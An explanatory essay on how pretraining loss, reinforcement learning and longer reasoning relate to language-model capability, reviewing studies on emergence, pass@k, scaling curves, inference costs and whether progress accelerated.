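Pachocki argues for loss as a measure of progress partly by matching levels of loss with the abilities that appeared at each level. This table is based on KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German-language account of the article.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
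| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful written-out reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | recent models | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

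We would expect this order if lower loss made models more able. But over the same four years, models also received more reinforcement learning, gave longer answers and gained more tools. Anything that grew steadily from 2022 to 2026 would fit the same order, so four points in time aren't enough to separate these influences.

OpenAI also matched the abilities to the losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki did make a forecast in advance, for a drop in loss from 0.70 to 0.68, but he didn't name an ability, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

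The mathematical results are the most informative of the four cases. According to KIberblick, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to the model near 0.76. Gradual improvements, such as researchers getting better at writing prompts, would not produce such an abrupt change, but better reinforcement learning could, if the new model had it. A cleaner test would give the same later training to several base models with different losses and check whether ability rises as loss falls.

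GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model a year and a half later, when the loss was still about 0.90. A loss near 0.91, roughly the GPT-4 level, may have been necessary for reasoning models, but it clearly wasn't sufficient.

Pachocki concedes that writing out reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the loss, and that one can't tell from a loss figure which tasks a model can do. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, so it is hard to tell how large an improvement is. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth.

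### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan replied with examples in which differences in loss do not match differences in ability. He measured ability with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model tends to do well on benchmarks below its level and badly on those above it. The method can therefore score a model tested on only some of the benchmarks, much as an examiner can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough other pupils sat both.

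oaoage gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Epoch AI's own index gives similar scores for two of the models, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't have mattered much for them. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equal more than a year and a half of progress at the faster rate, with practically no change in loss.

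If "scale" means pretraining, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support the second premise of the argument against scale, that models of equal scale can differ widely in ability. Their losses suggest that they share a base model or have very similar ones, and so have about the same number of parameters and the same pretraining compute. But o1 and o3 also used more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer, so the three models are not equal in total compute. These cases also don't support the conclusion that scale is not the main route, because they don't show how well the same later training would have worked on a base model with a loss of 0.99.

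GPT-4.5 is evidence both for and against the claim that lower loss means greater ability. It had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so loss can't rank two models whose post-training differs this much. It also had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither of those two is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 came out about nine months after GPT-4o, so some of that gain probably came from better post-training. Ivanov estimates that open reasoning models gain 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). If that rate applied here, post-training would account for about half of the 10 points and the better base model for the rest.

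The three Claude models gained 10 points at nearly the same loss. Seven of those points came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. The other three came earlier, so longer reasoning does not explain the whole gain.

These OpenAI models all come from a period when the company's loss barely moved. Their losses differ by less than 0.03, compared with 0.23 across the whole series. With so little variation in loss, something else has to explain the differences in ability, so these cases make loss look less informative than it is over a wider range. Ivanov's models vary much more, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A simple formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores on Epoch AI's index. The release date stands in for everything that improved outside pretraining. Newer models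 also tend to have lower losses, so a sample of 19 can't separate the two influences very precisely.

### What an average leaves out

Loss and correctness can also diverge within pretraining, because loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for questions with two possible answers and a model that is always equally confident. If the model is right a fraction a of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of c, its loss is

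−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence makes fewer mistakes but has a higher loss, 0.70, because each mistake has a loss of 4.6. At the same confidence, it would have to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's loss.

Averaging the loss over a long text can also hide an error that makes the whole output wrong. Suppose a model has to copy 1,000 digits, predicts 999 of them with near certainty and gives the last one a probability of only 0.001. That error adds 6.9 to the total loss but only 0.007 to the average. The copy is still wrong, just as one wrong character can stop a program from running. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of Transformers, if a model can copy some long enough string of digits confidently and correctly, there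 is another string that it copies wrongly with a loss almost as low. They found this pattern in a small network trained only to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, a released model, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In a further experiment, which followed a model through training, choosing a version by its loss gave the wrong one mainly when the test data differed from the training data. So loss is probably a better guide to performance on ordinary code, which is common in training data, than on the unusual problems that people most want models to solve.

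### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise quickly. Researchers call the abilities that appear this way emergent. Marín (2025) recounts in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* that Wei and colleagues documented such jumps in 2022, and that Schaeffer and colleagues then argued that the jumps may come from the choice of metric.

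Their objection is easy to see in a task where the answer is correct only if every step is correct. If the steps succeed independently and at the same rate, the chance of a correct answer is that rate raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | Correct answers, 20 steps | Correct answers, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | almost none |
| 95% | 36% | almost none |
| 99% | 82% | 5% |
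| 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

Success per step would improve steadily, but someone who counted only correct answers to the 300-step task would see no progress for years and then a breakthrough. This might partly explain OpenAI's mathematical results, since long proofs have many steps. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, though, so errors don't compound as simply as they do in the table.

On multiple-choice tests, loss can also fall without scores rising. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, its loss on that answer falls from 2.3 to 1.6. But if the probability of one wrong option rises from 8% to 25% at the same time, the model picks that option instead.

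Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, related the jumps in ability to loss rather than model size. They write that sceptics doubted emergence because the jumps could depend on the choice of metric and because small models sometimes show the supposedly emergent abilities too. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text from the same source. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, so a small model can catch up with a larger one if it trains for long enough. On some tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous metrics.

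This fits with Kaplan's examples better than it may seem to. Du and colleagues found that equal loss meant roughly equal ability among base models that shared a tokenizer, an architecture and a source of text. Kaplan compared finished models whose later training differed greatly.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, found less of a threshold. A typical model family comes in only three to five sizes, so a steep but smooth rise between two of them looks like a jump. The researchers filled in the gaps by combining about 100 public models from many families. To put the models on a common scale, they reduced each one's benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities, three of which explained about 97% of the variation. On this scale, the supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the researchers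 could predict its later part using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

The choice of metric and sparse data therefore explain some of the suddenness. The jumps still matter to users, who need working programs and valid proofs and get little from an answer that is right in 290 steps out of 300. A smooth curve also helps only with tasks that somebody has already thought to measure. Du and colleagues conclude that performance at a higher loss can't predict every ability that a lower loss will bring. Pachocki takes much the same position about the range from 0.70 to 0.68.

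### The best score a given amount of compute can reach

Another way to deal with differences in later training is to ask for the best result developers have achieved at each level of pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the formula

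score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log C)),

where C is the pretraining compute of the base model. The curve starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L. Scores above the curve counted 49 times as heavily in the fit as scores the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to using the single best model, because a few outliers could distort the result.

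They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. At 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the compute for GPT-4, the attainable scores were:

| Benchmark | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% | mostly |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% | yes |
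| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 54% | no, newer models beat it |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | yes |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 42% | yes |

Compute predicted this upper edge more reliably than it predicted the scores of base models, some of which scored lower than base models trained with less compute. This fits the idea that scale sets what a model could do and later training determines how much of that ability appears in its scores. But the edge describes only the models built so far, and a better training recipe could raise it.

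On MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, base models are already close to the edge, so later training adds little. A likely reason is that facts take up room in the parameters, as the experiments on storage showed, and practice at answering questions doesn't supply facts the model never stored. On MATH Level 5, base models are far below the edge, and better training has kept raising the attainable score. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, by the end of the period, the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach about 94% on the mathematics problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro. Hooker's observation that small new models beat large old ones therefore holds much better for mathematics than for knowledge.

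"Ceiling" may be too strong a word for the limit on knowledge. The estimate for 13-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Pro was just 15% at the start of the period. It later rose while the curve based on compute stayed stable, probably because developers trained small models on far more text. More parameters or more text can still raise the limit, but there seems to be no easy way to raise it without adding one or the other.

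Size also still matters for mathematics. In the researchers' model, the effect of size on the odds of a correct answer grew over the period, and by the end it was larger for mathematics than for MMLU-Pro. Newer models also raised the attainable mathematics score mainly at high levels of training compute, with little change at low levels. Even a small model can use that much compute if it is trained on enough data, since training 13 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

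Rising mathematics scores might also mean that test questions leaked into the training text. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 frontier models by comparing results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with results on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their older-test results would predict, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

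### A claimed ceiling on knowledge

Marín makes a stronger claim, that on some tasks accuracy doesn't improve at all as models grow. He tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% at every size, although the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. Marín concludes that the models learned to give wrong answers more confidently. On arithmetic, however, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

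The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A flat score just below that suggests that the models' answers didn't depend on the content of the questions. If the models always chose the same letter, for instance, their accuracy would be the share of questions for which that letter was correct. The losses also suggest this if they refer to the correct letter, as Marín's formula seems to imply. Even the best of these models had a higher loss than the 1.39 that comes from dividing the probability equally among the four letters. A model could lower its loss from 3.1 to 2.1 just by learning that the answer should be a letter, without doing any mathematics or giving a wrong option a high probability.

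The result may also depend on the choice of questions. In another of Marín's experiments, two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU, apparently on a very small sample.

Developers trained both families on no more than about 300 billion tokens per model, a fiftieth of the text used for Llama-3 8B. Both families also gained unusually little from scale. Ruan and colleagues measured how much general ability rose with compute in 12 model families, and OPT's rose the least. A tenfold increase in compute raised its score by 0.13, compared with 0.17 for Pythia and 0.52 for Llama-2. Marín, who ran the experiments in January 2024, leaves open whether the ceiling comes from the architecture or from these particular models. The architecture is unlikely to be the cause, because Chinchilla has the same basic architecture and had already scored 67.6% on the full MMLU in 2022.

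## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add to the same base model

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. But o3 also writes much longer answers, so the comparison combines two changes. The developer pays for reinforcement learning once, during training, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

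### How training on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer. In a simplified version of GRPO, a widely used method, each training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, say eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
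2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the known answer. In the standard setup that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
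4. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the above-average attempts more probable and those in the below-average attempts less probable.

During reinforcement learning, nobody shows the model how to reason. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess after a faulty argument earns the same reward as a sound solution.

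The model also learns nothing when all its attempts at a problem fail, because every reward then equals the average. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including a success. At 1% the chance is about 8%, and at 0.01% it is less than one in a thousand. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

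Models trained this way usually write longer answers. A network does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about two operations per parameter, so it can't use more computation on a difficult token than on an easy one. It can use more on a difficult problem by writing out intermediate steps, since twice as many tokens means about twice as much computation. The steps also serve as working memory, because the model takes them as input when it produces later tokens.

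In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang of the leaderboard study) measured both effects in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 19%, and the average response grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. The longer responses doubled the arithmetic per answer, from about 26 trillion to 52 trillion operations.

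### The test of many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out ones the base model already had. If it only brings them out, the base model should be able to produce the same solutions, but less often. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up at large k and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce.

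An invented example shows how a model can get better at k = 1 and worse at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, both models almost always solve the first problem. The base model almost always solves the second too, but the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving it.

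Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. They built the hybrid in the last column by combining the two models, to find out what the training had changed.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

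A user could not get the base model's result at 256 attempts without knowing which of the 256 answers was right. A common substitute is a majority vote, which takes the answer that comes up most often. With a vote over 16 attempts, the base model got 16.7% of the problems right, fewer than the trained model got right with a single answer, and used about eight times as many tokens. So even if the training only makes existing solutions more likely, it is very useful to users.

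Guessing also inflates pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would include the correct answer to about 23% of problems. Models would do better than this because they can rule out many wrong answers. So when the base model succeeds only after many samples, some of those successes are probably lucky, and pass@256 counts them the same as real solutions.

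### A few changed tokens

The hybrid runs both models and compares their most probable tokens at each position in the text. If the tokens match, the base model picks the next token in its usual, partly random way. If they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. They differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid achieved 90.5% of the trained model's gain at one attempt (95% interval 77% to 109%).

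This result is limited evidence that the training adds very little, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it, and the hybrid's responses were almost as long as the trained model's. A chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 might also play far better, and that improvement would still depend on the grandmaster's knowledge.

Simpler ways of getting the same gain from the base model were much less effective. Zhang and colleagues tried favouring the base model's more probable responses, so that a response twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. Across three pairs of models, this recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on a set of easier problems, and it produced no consistent gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered a surprising 35%.

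The trained model also writes "Wait" about six times per response, often before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever does. Inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule, always in the same kind of place, cut its accuracy from 10% to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when writing "Wait" is useful, which a fixed rule can't reproduce. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use behaviour it already has, though the experiment tested only a few rules on one small model.

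At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved more problems than the trained model, by 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was similar but could be due to chance. So the trained model's token choices seem to help on some problems that the trained model itself rarely solves, perhaps because its responses have become too similar to one another. In 16 responses to a problem, the trained model used only about three different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model and 10 for the hybrid. Pass@k depends on both what a model has learned and how varied its attempts are, so a drop at large k doesn't show that the training taught nothing.

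### Evidence that training can add skills

Critics of the conclusion that Yue and colleagues reached have given three main replies.

One possibility is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some of these tasks, the trained model kept its lead over the starting model even when both had many attempts at each problem. These included a few tasks that the starting model failed at every number of attempts tested. The trained model gained most on tasks where the starting model was weak. However, the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating a much larger one, so the comparison wasn't with a true base model.

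In another reply, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky guesses by counting an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final answer were right. On this measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k. This suggests that many of a base model's successes at large k come from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how accurate those judgments were.

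The last reply rests on invented tasks, which can't have appeared in the pretraining text. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two of them in a row. The model also got better at longer chains of operations, which it had never trained on. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-step problems did not produce this improvement.

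*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning could produce a new skill like this by improving simple steps that the model can already do some of the time, so that they combine into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. As a made-up example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.15%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time.

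Whether that is a new ability depends partly on the definition. The base model already had a tiny chance of solving the problem, but a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability. If any chance of success counted as an ability, training could almost never add one. A definition that limits the number of attempts is more useful. If the base model would not have produced a solution in any feasible number of attempts, training has added an ability for practical purposes.

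The ten-step example also shows how to get around the lack of a learning signal on hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a model never earns a reward on the problems it most needs to learn from. It argues that a curriculum can overcome this by ordering the training problems so that what the model learns from easier ones lets it occasionally solve harder ones.

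The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is compatible with both sides being right about different training runs. A fairly short run on competition mathematics, which is common in pretraining text, mostly makes the model produce good solutions more often. Longer runs, and runs on tasks built up in stages, seem able to do more than that. Nearly all of the experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies use, so they can't settle what the training adds to frontier models.

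### Gains that follow an S-shaped curve

If reinforcement learning can add ability, a developer will want to know how much more compute to spend on it. Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour.) They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

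R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate before that training starts, and A is the ceiling the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Pretraining loss follows a power law towards a floor, whereas this curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its shape comes partly from the metric, because a success rate can't go above 100% and so has to level off somewhere. In a review of earlier work, Laber and colleagues mention that some studies found success rates that levelled off, while others found a loss that fell as a power law.

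The formula separates how good a method can get from how fast it gets there. This matters because a short test may favour the wrong method. Suppose two methods start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 70% and reaches the halfway point after 4,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
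| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer who tested both for 1,000 GPU-hours and kept the better one would give up 8 percentage points in the full run.

Khatri and colleagues found that many popular choices, such as how to average the training signal over tokens or how to order the problems, mostly change how quickly the model improves. A few others change the ceiling on its performance, and a larger model had a much higher ceiling. They combined the best choices into one recipe and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the early part of the run predicted the rest well.

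The ceiling applies to a particular combination of model, training problems and method, not to reinforcement learning in general. It is hard to estimate from a run that has not begun to level off, and the irreducible loss in pretraining is hard to estimate for the same reason. For any one combination, the curve implies that additional compute eventually stops helping, and the developer then needs a better method, new problems or a stronger base model.

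### Whether the gains come from spending more on each answer

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning so far had come from the longer answers it makes possible. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he took to be its starting point. For each of three tests, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score with answers as short as the older model's. He attributed the improvement over the older model at that length to reinforcement learning, and the rest to the inference compute used for longer answers.

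| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the newer model's longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier estimated that the gain was split more evenly between training and longer answers. However, they compared the older model with the newer one's non-thinking mode, whose answers are about twice as long as the older model's, so part of the gain they attributed to training was due to length.

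Ord's figures show that most of the improvement is available only to those who pay for a long answer every time. They are less useful for deciding what caused the improvement, because the training and the longer reasoning depend on each other. Ord writes that the training teaches the model to use longer reasoning productively. If the older model had first written 30 times as much without the training, it would probably have gained little, and nearly all of the improvement would have come when the training was added. The failed attempts to improve Qwen3-4B by inserting "Wait" support this, since they show that prompting a model without this training to reflect doesn't always help.

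Claude 3.6 Sonnet also wasn't a base model, because Anthropic had already post-trained it. The comparison therefore leaves out whatever earlier reinforcement learning had contributed.

Ord's larger worry is that progress that relies on ever longer answers will become too expensive to use. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs can rise either because a model spends more on the same task or because it takes on bigger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Eight hours of human work costs eight times as much as one hour, but that doesn't make it less efficient. Only an increase in cost relative to human labour brings AI closer to being uneconomic. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing bigger tasks at about the same relative cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal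 results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article's charts use invented data.

A later analysis from the same organisation tested the idea with METR's time-horizon measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On successful attempts at tasks near that length, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Even with spending on each task limited to one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months, almost as fast as without a limit.

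Ord had reached the opposite conclusion from METR's data, finding moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He estimated a model's hourly cost by dividing the budget at which its time horizon stops growing by that horizon. According to the later analysis, this overstates the cost because the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model can solve, which may be several times longer than its horizon. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. Across the models compared, his method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times higher than the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon.

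This objection seems right, and the later analysis has better data on whether costs are rising relative to human labour. One weakness is that counting only successful attempts could make models look cheap, although costs still showed no upward trend when failures were included. Another is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a program can score, and models may be unusually cheap at these.

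The analysis also measures dollars, while Ord's comparison of the two Claude models counts tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold while models use ten times as many tokens for each hour of human work, the relative cost stays the same. The computation used on a given task may therefore still be rising even though costs are flat, but any increase has so far been affordable. At 3% of human cost, a company could spend about 30 times as much per task before a person became cheaper.

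### Solution length and model size

Answers would also take less computation if larger models needed fewer tokens to solve the same problem. Besides addition, Laber and colleagues tested their five models on checking whether brackets matched, deciding whether a string contained an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each model attempted 100 examples at each of 12 lengths, from 2 to 500 items. As with addition, larger models did better on longer examples, but their correct solutions were not clearly shorter. Larger models wrote slightly more on the bracket task at some settings and perhaps slightly less on the even-or-odd task.

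The list task is the most informative because, unlike a sum, it doesn't require writing anything out, so a more capable model could in principle just give the answer. Yet correct solutions got 43% to 48% longer each time the list doubled in length, and larger models were no briefer than smaller ones. A model with 70 billion parameters does about 47 times as much arithmetic per token as one with 1.5 billion, so an answer of the same length takes about 47 times as much compute.

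This may not hold far beyond small puzzles, and Laber and colleagues leave that question open. All five models learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so they may have learned to write solutions of similar length regardless of their own size. Developers also seldom reward brevity in training, so a larger model might be capable of shorter solutions without having learned to write them. These puzzles also have simple procedures that any of the models can follow. On a research problem, a more capable model may write much less because it sees early that an approach won't work, and puzzles of this type don't test for that.

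*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested whether longer answers can reduce accuracy. On the 115 problems where small models had beaten large ones, it told seven models to answer briefly, in under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to 67%, while the small models' fell from 84% to 81%. On the selected mathematics and science questions, the large models overtook the small ones. The paper concludes that the large models already had the ability, but needlessly long answers kept them from using it.

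The way the problems were chosen weakens this conclusion. Part of the large models' poor result was presumably bad luck, so almost any change of wording would have raised their average. To show that brevity helps, the experiment would also have had to include the other 1,370 problems, where a 50-word limit might lower accuracy. Accuracy fell for both groups when the models had to give only the answer, so some reasoning was useful.

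The models in that study also wrote only about 200 tokens by default, compared with thousands for a reasoning model, and rambling on an easy question is quite different from checking a long proof. The result fits the experiments on "Wait", where extra words helped a model only if they came at the right point.

### When the companies sped up

If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add so much, progress should have sped up when developers adopted them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures by fitting several kinds of curve to older models' results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On each of the three, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted about as well as any other curve.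 Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning.

The faster improvement after the jump is more interesting than the jump itself, because a single boost from longer answers should have raised scores once without changing the rate of improvement. But the trend can't show whether more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning or written-out reasoning mattered most, since all three arrived within a few months of each other.

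The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers easily. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to check.

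A trend based on the best model from any company can also hide differences between companies. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. OpenAI's most obvious jump came with its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's scores rose more evenly in that period. Anthropic's most obvious jump came in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which by one estimate represented about half a year's normal progress in two months.

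These two jumps may have different causes. OpenAI's came from better use of an existing base model and more compute per answer. Outside observers suspect that Mythos Preview was much larger than its predecessors, in which case Anthropic's jump came largely from scale. The jumps also happened at different times, which counts against explanations that should affect the whole industry at once, such as AI tools making all AI researchers faster. Fitting one smooth curve through both companies' best models can make two separate jumps look like continuous acceleration.

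The scores since then don't clearly show whether OpenAI has sped up a second time. OpenAI's Pro models rose from 150.3 on Epoch AI's index in October 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, or about 21 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since reasoning models appeared. However, the two scores are uncertain enough that the true rate could be no faster than before.

### A second kind of scaling

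On AIME, reinforcement learning on checkable problems improved Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model as much as doubling the model's size did. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 10.3% of the problems. Reinforcement learning raised that to 19.8%, the same score as the 8-billion-parameter base model without reinforcement learning. The same training raised the larger model's score to 28.3%, so the gains from size and training added up almost completely.

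With 256 attempts, the larger base model solved 68.3% of the problems and the smaller one 61.6%, while reinforcement learning left both scores about the same or slightly lower. A larger model seems able to find more solutions given enough attempts, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to find them on the first try. This result covers only one pair of models and one fairly short type of training run, but it is close to the distinction critics of scale draw between capacity and its use.

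It doesn't support their conclusion, though, because reinforcement learning depends on the base model at every stage. It needs some successful attempts to learn from, and a stronger base model succeeds on harder problems. Khatri and colleagues also found that a larger model reached a higher ceiling. A company that stopped improving its base models would probably get less and less from further reinforcement learning, at least until it found better methods or problems.

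Reinforcement learning is also a way of using more compute, and developers could scale it very quickly while it was a small share of total training compute. If a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, increasing reinforcement learning 100-fold only roughly doubles the total. Another 100-fold increase would multiply the total by about 50, so developers can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

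If scaling includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating each answer, then a large part of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 probably came from scale, though the exact share is unknown.

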